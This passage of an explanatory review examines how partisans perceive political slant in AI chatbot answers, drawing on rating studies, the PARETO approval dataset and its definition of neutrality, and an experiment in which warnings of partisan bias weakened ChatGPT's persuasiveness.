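| Pure detection of slant | A lean to the left | The same lean to the left |

The relative effect fits these ratings best. On 18 of the 30 questions, both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and Republicans saw the stronger slant. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. A later round of ratings, which Hall describes in his essay, had the same pattern. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of the five major models, but Democrats also saw it in three of them.

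These results are strong evidence against the claim that partisans see hostility regardless of the measured slant. Democrats had thousands of chances to say that a chatbot favoured Republicans, but on average they said that most of the models favoured Democrats. Respondents also rated an answer about the death penalty from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-slanted and saw Gemini leaning right on three topics, so they were not simply calling everything left-wing.

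Detection alone doesn't explain the ratings either, because two groups that were only detecting the slant of the answers would have given the same ratings. But the gap between the parties doesn't show which was more accurate. Republicans may have exaggerated the slant, or Democrats may have missed some of it because the answers sounded reasonable to them.

The original finding about balanced news could still be true of chatbots. In the formula, the two readers report opposite slants only when an answer lies between their neutral points. If most of the answers were well to the left, few could have produced the strong effect, and the models closest to neutral are the best place to look for it.

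That makes the exceptions important. Democrats did not see a left slant in one of the eight companies' models, or in two of the five models in the later round. If they saw those models as leaning right while Republicans saw them as leaning left, both sides were seeing hostility in the same nearly balanced answers. But Democrats may have seen no slant at all, in which case only Republicans were seeing hostility. Harrison and Hall report only that Democrats did not see a left slant, so either is possible.

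Harrison says that the averages for Google and DeepSeek were indistinguishable from neutral. Yet Democrats saw a slant in the models of every company but one, so at least one of these two companies must have seemed left-leaning to both parties, which is hard to reconcile with a neutral average. Perhaps Harrison counted any average below zero as a slant in one case and only statistically reliable ones in the other. The seven-to-eight comparison may therefore depend on a very small difference.

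Party averages also hide disagreement within each party. Suppose 25 percent of Democrats saw a model as leaning left, 20 percent saw it as leaning right and 55 percent saw no slant. The Democratic average would be −0.05, a slight lean to the left. If the Democrats who saw a lean to the right were the most likely to complain, a company could receive many complaints from the left about a model that Democrats on average thought favoured them.

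### How the sample and the question could change the result

Most people who call themselves Democrats or Republicans are less committed than the activists who watched the news from Beirut or the managers and union members who read about the UPS strike. A sample of campaigners might show a wider gap between the parties, perhaps wide enough for the Democrats to see a lean to the right. Hall describes the respondents as a representative sample of Americans, while Shibu says they used AI. If the study left out people who avoid AI, it missed anyone who had given up on chatbots for seeming hostile.

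The researchers' choice to ask about direction may matter more. A model that recommends a large rise in the minimum wage takes the position most Democrats hold, and a Democrat can recognise this without thinking the answer unfair. If the researchers had asked whether the answer was biased against the reader's own views, the same Democrat would have said no and a Republican might have said yes. The students in the Beirut study also rated the direction of bias, but the networks had not ended their reports by recommending a policy, and opponents can agree more easily on the direction of an answer that openly takes a side.

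The study is therefore strong evidence that Democrats can recognise a lean towards their own party, but weaker evidence that they object to it. This difference matters to a developer interpreting complaints, because people seldom write to a company about a slant they like.

### An instruction to be neutral

The researchers also instructed models to take a neutral stance, then had people judge the new answers. The models then used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Without the instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that execution allows no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model given the instruction presented strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

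Readers saw less slant in the neutral answers and thought they were higher quality. The Polarization Research Lab notes that the perceived left lean fell particularly among Republicans. That may simply be because Republicans had seen more of it to begin with, so there was more to reduce.

Under the formula, Democrats may have seen the neutral answers as slanted to the right. In the earlier example, moving an answer from −3 to −1 reduced the slant the Republican saw, but the Democrat saw as much as before, in the opposite direction. But a balanced answer might instead bring the two readers closer together, for instance by giving each some arguments they recognise. To tell which happened, we would need to know whether Democrats rated the neutral answers at zero or to the right of it.

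The commercial benefit was small, with Republicans reporting only modestly more interest in using the models in future. Grimmer told Fox Business that he and his colleagues think perceived slant affects whether customers come back, but the experiment measured only what people said they would do after reading a few answers. Many people choose a chatbot because it writes good code or came with their phone, so a modest effect on interest is unsurprising.

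In the later round, Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers judged unslanted. He takes this as a sign that Americans do not want a sycophantic AI that repeats their views. The comparison alone is weak evidence, because a reader who likes an answer may call it both good and fair. Partisans also rated answers slanted towards their own party higher than their opponents did. The neutral instruction is better evidence, because the researchers used it to change the answers and quality ratings rose.

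### Could readers be mistaking facts for slant?

An accurate answer can help one party's case. If readers call such answers slanted, a company that follows their ratings will train its models to be vague about facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that readers mistaking accuracy for slant explains their results, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and because Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many of them.

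The first reason is persuasive for the death penalty, because people can agree about the facts and still disagree about whether the state should execute anyone. It is less persuasive for tariffs, since economists have studied who pays them. The 2026 LessWrong forum post *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias* argues that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to be harmful, and that most Republicans used to cite this evidence proudly. On this view, a model that criticises tariffs may sound left-wing only because the Republican party has changed its position.

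Agreement between the parties doesn't prove that a model is biased either. If a model correctly answers that a particular tariff raised prices, a Democrat and a Republican may both see that this helps the Democrats' case and report a lean to the left. Their agreement makes it unlikely that partisan hostility produced the rating, but they could still be reacting to a fact.

Hall warned that what users see as neutral may not match what is correct. He told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that the team planned to test questions on which the facts are clear. He said readers might see bias even in an answer that only promises to state the facts.

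In his essay, Hall gives an example of neutrality taken too far. In February 2024 someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini answered that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the answer. He wants models to lay out the main perspectives when a question depends on values or the evidence is mixed, and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. A developer can't determine from ratings of slant which kind of question a model has been asked.

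### Newer models and cheaper measurements

Companies have since replaced the models in this study. The first round included models released as late as April 2025. The round in Hall's essay covered the major models available by late summer that year, and the order had already changed. Readers now saw Grok as the most left-slanted and Gemini as the only one without a noticeable lean to the left. In the first round, DeepSeek's models had also seemed close to neutral. A ranking from either round is a poor guide to the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

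The LessWrong post has more recent evidence, though from AI judges. Its author repeated Schaul's test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. With Schaul's instructions, including the 30-word limit, GPT-5.5 gave about as many one-sided answers as Schaul had found. The share of its answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62 percent without the word limit and to 34 percent without any of the instructions. It fell to 15.8 percent when the author also dropped questions on which few Democrats or few Republicans take the position assigned to their side. Claude's share fell to zero under the same conditions.

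When the judges assessed the overall leaning of those answers, however, they rated 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5 percent solidly left. An answer can evidently present both sides and still favour one. They rated 81.1 percent of Claude's answers even-handed. Partisan readers might see more or less slant than the judges did, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models were poor at predicting which answers people would call biased.

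People's ratings of a model's default answers also may not reflect everything its users see. The Algorithms+Elections Project compared the slant of ChatGPT answers that drew on memory with that of answers that did not. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory. This extra difference is small enough for ratings of default answers to remain useful, at least for people who ask plain questions and do not state their party.

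Cost is a bigger obstacle. Hall told Harrison that surveys this large are too expensive to run regularly. He suggested that companies could question small groups of users from time to time and train an AI to predict their reactions, but said in 2025 that such predictions were not yet accurate. Companies already collect much cheaper feedback through the like and dislike buttons under chatbot answers. The three researchers told Fox Business that this signal is cruder, because users may click dislike for reasons other than slant.

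## Approval of chatbot answers from both sides of twenty issues

To find out whether people object to the lean they see in a chatbot's answer, Stray and colleagues collected 208,152 ratings of 1,600 AI answers from 7,434 Americans. They named the dataset PARETO, after the economic concept they use to define neutrality.

The study covered 20 issues on which Americans disagree mainly about values, such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty. For each issue, it used ten questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. One asked for opinions on gun control, while another asked whether immigration officers could arrest a neighbour who spoke Spanish and slammed a door. Five models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick) answered every question in about 150 words, with no instructions about politics. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side,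 then condensed the two into a balanced response with one short paragraph per side, both the same length. Each side came first in half of these responses.

Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had received. Before reading, participants said which side of the issue they were on, and the researchers grouped them by that position rather than by party. A Democrat who supports the death penalty, for example, counted as conservative on that issue. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, so grouping by party would have put many people on the wrong side of an issue.

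Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is biased against my view". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 is "agree". An average approval of 0.68 therefore does not mean that 68 percent of people approved.

### Maximum equal approval

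Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed defining a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with the same approval rate on both sides. He modelled this on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which asks editors to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute would accept as a fair account of their views.

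The version in PARETO uses average approval scores and has two steps. The first is to discard any answer that another answer beats, by scoring higher with one side and at least as high with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The second is to choose the answer on the frontier for which the two sides' scores are closest:

y* = arg min |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, for y in P

Here s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval scores for answer y, and "arg min" means the answer that makes the difference smallest.

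Suppose a chatbot could give either of two answers about gun control. Answer A scores 0.74 with defenders of gun rights and 0.50 with people who want stricter controls. Answer B scores 0.66 and 0.64. Each answer scores higher than the other with one side, so both are on the frontier. The gap is 0.24 for A and 0.02 for B, which makes B the answer of maximum equal approval. A refusal that scored 0.30 with both sides would have no gap, but the first step rules it out because B scores higher with both.

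The formula can give odd results when there are only a few answers to choose from. If answer A scored 0.80 with one side and 0.61 with the other, and answer B scored 0.60 and 0.62, the formula would select B, even though the first side's approval is 0.20 lower and the second side's only 0.01 higher. Stray and colleagues also tried choosing the answer whose lower score was highest, which would select A, and comparing the ratio of the two scores. The choice of rule hardly mattered in their data, where the balanced response came out best on 60 percent of the issues under all three.

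### What each side approved of

The table shows average approval across the 20 issues, and how often each kind of answer achieved maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
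| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Conservative argument (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal argument (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Both sides gave the balanced responses nearly 0.7, which is higher than they should have if partisans generally saw balanced answers as hostile. Each side gave about 0.47 to an argument against its view and about 0.75 to an argument for it, so both rated the balanced responses almost as highly as arguments for their own side.

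The statement about bias is a more direct test because it concerns bias against the reader's own view. The researchers reversed its scores so that a higher number means less perceived bias, and the balanced responses averaged above 0.60 on both sides. Each side therefore tended to disagree that these answers were biased against it. The strong claim about the hostile media effect fails here because it requires both averages to fall on the hostile side of the midpoint. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, but this would have made the chatbot answers look more hostile, so it can't explain the result.

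On the same statement, liberals rated the default answers of every model except Grok higher than conservatives did. This fits the left-leaning slant that both parties saw in most of the 24 models they judged. In PARETO, people on the liberal side approved of GPT's default answers slightly more than the balanced ones (0.72 against 0.69), while people on the conservative side clearly preferred the balanced ones (0.68 against 0.60).

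Grok's scores from liberals and conservatives were nearly equal, but neither side approved of its answers much, and they reached the Pareto frontier on only one of the 20 issues. The averages also hide large gaps on individual issues. Liberals approved more than conservatives did of its answers on abortion and affirmative action, while conservatives approved more of its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

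In PARETO, every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the best answers on school vouchers and hate speech reached 0.70. Stray had expected less agreement on the hardest questions. He suggested that because of the hostile media effect, even the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win the approval of only 20 percent of each side. But all 20 issues in PARETO came from American domestic politics, and none resembled the Middle East conflict that produced strong reactions at Stanford.

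### Abortion, policing and the cost of balance

On average, people on each side liked balanced answers about 8 percent less than arguments for their own side. The difference was much larger on some issues, such as abortion for conservatives (26 percent) and shifting police funding to social services for liberals (14 percent).

These two figures are imprecise because only about 90 people on each side rated each kind of answer on a given issue. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the loss on police funding. The two figures are also the extremes among 40 combinations of issue and side, so chance has probably exaggerated them, but the loss on abortion is too large for chance to explain entirely.

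The drop could also be large enough to amount to a hostile reaction. If conservatives gave the argument against abortion their average score of 0.74, a 26 percent drop would put the balanced response at 0.55, just above neutral. If the drop was instead 0.26 points on the scale, the balanced response would have scored 0.48, slightly below neutral.

Stray and colleagues attribute such losses to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. They argue that the balanced responses were not biased, because each side had its own paragraph. Paragraphs of the same length can still differ in how strong their arguments are, but each one was a shortened version of an argument for that side, and people generally approved of the full versions, so weak arguments seem unlikely to be the main cause.

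People may also approve less of a balanced response than of one that argues only their side because they disagree with half of it, even if they think it is fair and don't feel attacked. The fairness ratings support this explanation. Averaged over all the issues, scores for "This AI response is fair" were at most 2 percent lower for balanced responses than for arguments on the reader's own side.

The fairness ratings also suggest a double standard, since people thought an argument for their own view was about as fair as an answer that gave both views. According to *When do we care about political neutrality?*, clear majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents say they prefer news with no point of view to news that shares theirs. But in PARETO, the conservative argument had the highest approval among conservatives on 85 percent of the issues, and the liberal argument had the highest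 approval among liberals on 70 percent. These people may not have been hypocrites, since they saw each answer on its own and some may not have noticed what it left out.

### What participants wrote

Participants also had to explain what they liked or disliked about each answer. The researchers listed common reasons using AI models and their own reading of the comments, then had a smaller model tag each comment with the reasons it contained. They counted an answer as disliked if the participant's average score across all seven statements was 0.25 or lower.

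By that measure, participants disliked 4 percent of the balanced responses they read, 7 percent of the default answers and 14 percent of the one-sided ones. Yet 45 percent of the comments on disliked balanced responses complained that the answer was one-sided. Participants read about 3,700 balanced responses, so roughly 70 people, or less than 2 percent of those who read one, made this complaint about an answer that gave both sides equal space. These complaints are the study's clearest examples of the hostile media effect.

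Another 10 percent of these comments, or about 15, objected to false balance, like the opponent of school vouchers who insisted that the question did not have two sides. That is too few people to account for the loss of approval on abortion. But the tags would not cover people whose approval fell only from "strongly agree" to "neither agree nor disagree", and many such people could produce a large average loss.

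The opposite mistake may have been more common. Among people who liked a one-sided argument, 14 percent praised it for being balanced, in about 350 comments, though the model that tagged the comments may have misread some of them. People who mistake an argument that favors their side for a balanced one would not show up in a count of complaints.

### When "biased" means "I disapprove"

People who approved of an answer also tended to say that it was fair, included their view and was not biased. The correlations were moderate to strong, and Stray and colleagues conclude that the statements all measure a single attitude, which they call ideologically motivated approval.

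Researchers who study trust in news have found the same pattern. *Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1986 study in which Gaziano and McGrath asked people to rate newspapers and television news on qualities such as fairness and accuracy. The ratings formed a single factor, meaning that people who rated a source highly on one quality generally rated it highly on the others. Meyer's 1988 scale combines bias with fairness, comprehensiveness, accuracy and trustworthiness. Critics object that researchers built such scales from items that happened to correlate, without first defining credibility, and that the ratings may reflect only a general impression of the source.

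People who call an answer biased may therefore partly mean that they disapprove of it. The correlations don't show which judgement comes first. A reader may notice a slant and disapprove because of it, or may dislike the conclusion and then look for something to call biased. A confusing answer might also get poor ratings on everything. Participants rated all the statements about an answer on the same screen, so one general impression could easily have influenced every rating.

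But the statements are not interchangeable. The one about bias had the weakest correlations with the others. The researchers think this is because agreeing with it is criticism, while agreeing with the others is praise, and people find reversed statements harder to answer. People may also judge bias partly separately from the other qualities. Balance lowered approval ratings by about 8 percent and fairness ratings by 2 percent or less. Two ratings can correlate strongly because the same people give high scores on both, yet still change by different amounts when the text changes. A developer who asks about both approval and fairness can learn whether people think an answer is unfair or merely disagree with it.

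### Whose approval, and of what

The participants were U.S. residents recruited through Prolific, an online panel of people who take paid surveys. By design, 45 percent were conservative, 40 percent liberal and 15 percent moderate. Conservatives were harder to recruit, so the researchers raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to attract more of them. Conservatives who deeply distrust AI may not have signed up, in which case the study overestimates conservatives' approval of the chatbot answers.

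The survey recorded which side people took but not how strongly they felt. In the news experiments, committed activists reacted far more than people with a mild preference, so the averages may be a poor guide to how campaigners would react. The 4 percent who disliked the balanced responses may also be the people most likely to complain to a company.

Participants judged answers to questions that other people had written. They approved less of answers to charged questions than of answers to neutral ones, and someone who writes a charged question might approve even less. Participants also couldn't argue back or ask for more detail, as they could in a conversation. None of the answers drew on earlier chats, a kind of personalisation that the Algorithms+Elections Project says audits typically leave out.

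The study is also narrower than the original plan. *Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed including factual questions on which experts largely agree, and measuring people's opinions before and after they read an answer. PARETO does neither, so it can't show whether both sides would approve of an accurate answer that contradicts one of them, or whether the answers they approve of change their minds.

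### Approval, neutrality and truth

Approval scores measure readers' reactions, and an answer can please both sides without being neutral or true. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it. Stray and colleagues agree that a question about values has no objectively neutral answer. Drawing on conflict mediation, they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of both sides, as a mediator must. They would rather have some AI systems that everyone trusts than a separate one for each faction, though they don't think every AI has to be neutral.

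Stray rejects the alternative of calling an answer neutral if it changes nobody's mind. A chatbot trained to meet that standard, Stray argues, would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the evidence might persuade someone.

The researchers hypothesize that answers approved by both sides will tend to be accurate, because people will mark down misleading arguments from their opponents and weak arguments from their own side. They leave this for future work, and their own results give some reason to doubt it. They told GPT-5.4 to state the one-sided arguments as facts, yet people thought the argument for their own side was about as fair as a balanced response. Readers may catch their opponents' errors more reliably than their own side's. That could be enough to keep answers accurate where the two sides disagree, but neither side would object to a false belief they share.

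A chatbot might also win approval for balance by giving weak ideas more space than they deserve, for example by presenting fringe views of climate change alongside mainstream ones. American broadcasting had a similar problem. *AI's Political Architecture* recounts that the Fairness Doctrine required stations from 1949 to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics of such neutrality complained of false equivalence, and many people believe the rule led broadcasters to avoid controversy altogether.

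The researchers would include only positions that many people hold. They suggest a rule that guarantees representation to any like-minded group making up at least a quarter of the population when an answer has room for four positions. The rule counts supporters and ignores the quality of their evidence. Stray defends representing people rather than ideas, and argues that when a fringe belief starts to affect many people, it is better to let it "fail on the merits" than to leave it out. He and his colleagues make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

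Equal approval has a further weakness if one side is more suspicious of AI than the other. In the illustrative formula, the Republican's neutral point is +2 and the Democrat's is −2. Suppose their approval falls equally with every point of slant they perceive. If neither has beliefs about the source, they approve equally of an answer at 0. If the Republican believes that chatbots lean left, so that c is −1, the Republican perceives s − 3 and the Democrat perceives s + 2. These are equally far from zero when s is +0.5, so the answer of maximum equal approval moves half a point to the right only because the Republican distrusts chatbots. PARETO's balanced responses received nearly equal scores, so this is probably not a large problem on average, but it could be on an issue like abortion, where one side strongly resists balance.

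## An experiment that told users ChatGPT was biased against their party

PARETO's participants didn't know which model had written an answer, so their opinions of ChatGPT or OpenAI could hardly affect their ratings. Ordinary users know which chatbot they are using and may have heard politicians attack it. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that President Trump's AI adviser accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", the same charge that inspired a federal order, and that the company's chief executive promised its models were not politically biased. Democrats, meanwhile, are increasingly concerned about technology companies aligning themselves with the Trump administration, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

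In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison of Leiden University tested the effect of such accusations. They warned some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, then had all participants talk to the same chatbot.

### Four messages and one chatbot

DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited people online in December 2025 and January 2026 and asked them about six economic topics. For each topic, participants chose between a common belief and a statement closer to the consensus among academic economists. Some of the common beliefs were that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. The researchers call these beliefs misconceptions, and 93 percent of participants held at least one with at least moderate conviction.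 The analysis covers 2,144 of these participants, who each discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1, a ChatGPT model.

Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read that no AI system is perfectly neutral and that they should treat its answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

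The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read that it included left-leaning material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, while Democrats read that it included right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites.

The fourth group read a stronger version that also described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party, and saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House. The statements about Altman were true and the photographs were real.

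Everyone then had a three-round conversation with the chatbot. The researchers gave it the same instructions for all four groups, which were to persuade the user to adopt the economists' view with whatever arguments, tone and style would work best, but without making up evidence. They gave it the user's answer to the economic question but did not mention the user's party or the warning.

### How much persuasion the warnings cost

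Agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by an average of 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the warning about training data and 0.86 after the stronger warning. The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40), and the warning about training data reduced it by 23 percent (9 to 35). In the control group, 34.4 percent of people completely abandoned the misconception, compared with 22.1 percent after the stronger warning, a difference of about one person in eight.

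The two partisan warnings differed by 0.07 points, which could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the photograph and the donations added anything. The general warning made almost no difference (0.03 points, standard error 0.09). Telling people which side the chatbot favours seems to matter more than telling them that AI can be biased. But the general warning also mentioned that companies try to reduce bias, which may have reassured people.

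The 28 percent figure may be too low. Every group talked to the chatbot, so the experiment didn't measure how much agreement would have fallen without a conversation. The researchers selected people who expressed a belief fairly strongly, and such people tend to give somewhat lower answers when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. If that alone lowered agreement by 0.20 points, the chatbot's own effect would be 1.00 points in the control group and 0.66 after the stronger warning, a 34 percent reduction.

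An earlier pilot with 500 Americans had also found that such warnings weakened persuasion but did not eliminate it. In *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral*, DiGiuseppe suggested that chatbots can persuade across party lines primarily because people see them as neutral. Tormala and Lu's research partly supports this idea. They found that people are more receptive to opposing messages when told that they come from AI, which people consider better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford, 2025).

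The larger experiment suggests that ChatGPT's apparent neutrality is only one reason it persuades people, since most of the persuasion remained after the warning. However, some people may have ignored or disbelieved the warning. If it changed only half the group's view of ChatGPT, and reduced persuasion only among them, the average reduction in that half would be 0.68 points, more than half of the control group's 1.20.

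### Arguing back

People who distrust a chatbot might skim its replies, dismiss them or argue. To find out which, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another model, GPT-5 mini, read pairs of conversations and choose the one with the more argumentative human. In a separate round, the model compared how dismissive the humans were. Each conversation appeared in about 30 comparisons for each quality.

They turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which works somewhat like a chess rating. If two users have argumentativeness scores a and b, the model estimates the probability that the judge will choose the first as

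e^a / (e^a + e^b)

A user who scores 1 should therefore beat one who scores 0 about 73 percent of the time.

People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, and showed little sign of becoming more dismissive. The news experiments left open whether readers who expect bias judge by the label alone. In a conversation, at least, such readers seem to engage with the text and look for faults in it. The belief about the source (c in the illustrative formula) may therefore have its effect partly by changing how people interpret the content (d).

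But the transcripts don't show that arguing protected people from persuasion. People tend to object to replies they find unconvincing, so the extra arguments may be a result of resistance as well as a cause.

The stronger warning also led people to rate the chatbot as less persuasive afterwards (by 0.31 standard deviations) and made them less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again (by 0.20). Their general trust in AI chatbots fell too, but by only 0.10.

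### What the warnings did to perceived bias

After the conversation, participants said whether ChatGPT had a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or neither. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see a bias against their own party. Both partisan warnings made Republicans and Democrats more likely to see such a bias, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

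In the formula, this is a change in c, because random assignment made the groups alike on average and the model and its instructions were the same. In the first worked example, the Republican and the Democrat perceived an answer at s = −1 as −3 and +1. If each reads that the chatbot favours the other party, so that c is −1 for the Republican and +1 for the Democrat, both perceive the same answer as more hostile, at −4 and +2.

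The live conversation complicates this a little, because only the chatbot's first reply was independent of the warning. Later replies responded to what the user had written, so a user who argued more may have received different replies, and s may have changed as well.

Participants may also have called ChatGPT biased because they had just read that it was, without perceiving any bias themselves. Between 76 and 80 percent correctly remembered which bias, if any, their message had mentioned. The loss of persuasion is harder to explain as repetition, because nobody had told participants what to think about rent control.

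The warning to Republicans was closer to the truth, since audits and blind ratings generally place OpenAI's models on the left. Yet the stronger warning reduced persuasion at least as much among Democrats, and the parties did not reliably differ (p = 0.40). Evidently, an accusation of bias can reduce persuasion even when it doesn't match the measured slant.

### Accusations against the press

Politicians were accusing journalists of bias long before chatbots existed. Eveland and Shah cite the first President Bush's 1992 slogan, "Annoy the media: Re-elect Bush". In *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns*, Watts, Domke and colleagues (1999) attributed the growing belief that the press was liberal to coverage of such accusations, which they found came mainly from conservative leaders. But the study covers only the 1988, 1992 and 1996 campaigns, and the growing belief in bias could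 also have encouraged politicians to complain about it.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In two described in *Politicians and the News Media* (2010), everyone read news about elected officials, and some also read a politician's attack on the source. The attacks increased perceived bias whichever party they came from, and even when people read them after the article. Those who read the attack afterward must have revised their opinion of an article they had already read, which supports treating c as a separate term. The chatbot experiment gave the warning first, so it can't show whether the warning changed how people read the chatbot's answers or how they judged them afterward.

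*Undermining the Fourth Estate* (2025) finds a similar pattern over a longer period, using 10.7 million congressional floor speeches. When one party's politicians criticised the media more, that party's supporters later thought less of journalists. This held even when the analysis adjusted for supporters' general trust in institutions and for trends in newspapers' editorial bias.

People who believe an outlet is biased may find the bias they expect. In a 2004 study by Baum and Gussin, described in *Issue Bias*, liberals tended to find a conservative slant in content they thought came from a conservative outlet, even when it really came from one they thought was liberal. Conservatives did the reverse.

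News about chatbots' slant could have a similar effect. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) described Schaul's tests to Fox News readers. The article reports a measurement, but a Republican who reads it before opening ChatGPT has seen something very like the experiment's milder warning.

But the accusations have not turned Republicans against AI in general. In a poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring some Republicans. The poll did not ask about political slant, so some of these Republicans may like AI and still think chatbots lean left.

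### Taking opponents for bots

People can judge a text differently after hearing an accusation of bias, but they can also change their beliefs about a source because they dislike the text. Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz (2023), in *Political bot bias in the perception of online discourse*, asked 491 Americans whether eight Twitter replies came from humans or bots (accounts run by software). On a scale from 1 (definitely human) to 7 (definitely a bot), Republicans gave the liberal tweets an average of 3.69, and Democrats gave them 3.17. Democrats gave the conservative tweets an average of 4.39, and Republicans gave them 3.82.

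Both parties rated the conservative tweets as more bot-like on average than the liberal ones, but the difference was much larger among Democrats. This pattern resembles the relative hostile media effect more than the strong one, in which Republicans would have rated the liberal tweets as more bot-like.

A second study used tweets from real people and from a Russian influence operation. Participants could partly tell them apart, rating the Russian tweets 4.26 and those from real people 3.29, but the partisan difference was about the same for both kinds. In another study, the researchers told people that a tweet praising a politician from the other party came from either a person or a bot. People trusted the tweet's message more when they were told it came from a person (an average of 3.02 out of 7) than when they were told it came from a bot (1.72).

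Other researchers have found the same tendency, though not always in everyone. *Not our kind of crowd!* reports that partisan leanings explained systematic errors when 619 people tried to tell human profiles from bots. In *Disagree?* (2021), a study of 151 people, the tendency appeared only in a subgroup of Twitter users.

These studies cast doubt on the formula's assumption that c is independent of the answer. If a disagreeable answer convinces a user that ChatGPT is biased, c will change and the next answer will seem more hostile. The bot studies didn't follow people through a series of messages, so they can't show whether suspicion builds this way.

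### One conversation with an older model

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, and measured beliefs immediately after one short conversation. The warning's effect might wear off within days, or a user might decide after many conversations that the chatbot seems fair. But someone who follows politics may hear the accusation every week. The researchers also delivered the warnings themselves, and people might react differently to the same claim from a politician they admire or despise.

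Everyday users also seldom face a chatbot set up to change their minds. A person asking ChatGPT to explain rent control has less to resist, so a warning about bias might matter less. The experimental chatbot also had no access to the user's earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory moves answers slightly towards the user's own party, which might make a claim that it is biased against that party a little harder to believe.

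Strong partisans did not react reliably more than weak ones, nor did people more hostile to the other party. That seems to conflict with the news experiments in which the most committed people saw the most bias, but this experiment may have been too small to detect such differences. The researchers planned for about 500 people in each group, enough to detect an overall effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects in two equal halves of the sample would take about four times as many people.

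### When it is reasonable to discount the chatbot

A user who learns that a source is slanted should trust it less on some questions, but not all. Suppose a Democratic user thinks there is a 20 percent chance that tax cuts fail to pay for themselves. The chatbot argues that they don't pay for themselves, and the user can't check its reasons. How much the user should change their estimate depends on how likely the chatbot would be to argue this whether or not it is true. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column is calculated using Bayes' rule.

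| User's view of the chatbot | Chance it argues this if it is true | Chance it argues this if it is false | User's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Leans left | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Leans right | 50% | 5% | 71% |

The Democrats in the experiment had read that ChatGPT leaned right. A Democrat who discounted its case against tax cuts for that reason was making a mistake, because a right-leaning chatbot would usually defend tax cuts. When it criticises them, the user should be at least as persuaded as by an even-handed chatbot. The same criticism from a left-leaning chatbot should carry little weight, since it might well criticise tax cuts whatever the evidence.

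Some participants may have made it. The warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception matched the position of the user's party, so they seem to have worked even when the chatbot argued against its supposed slant. However, these comparisons split the sample into smaller groups and different topics.

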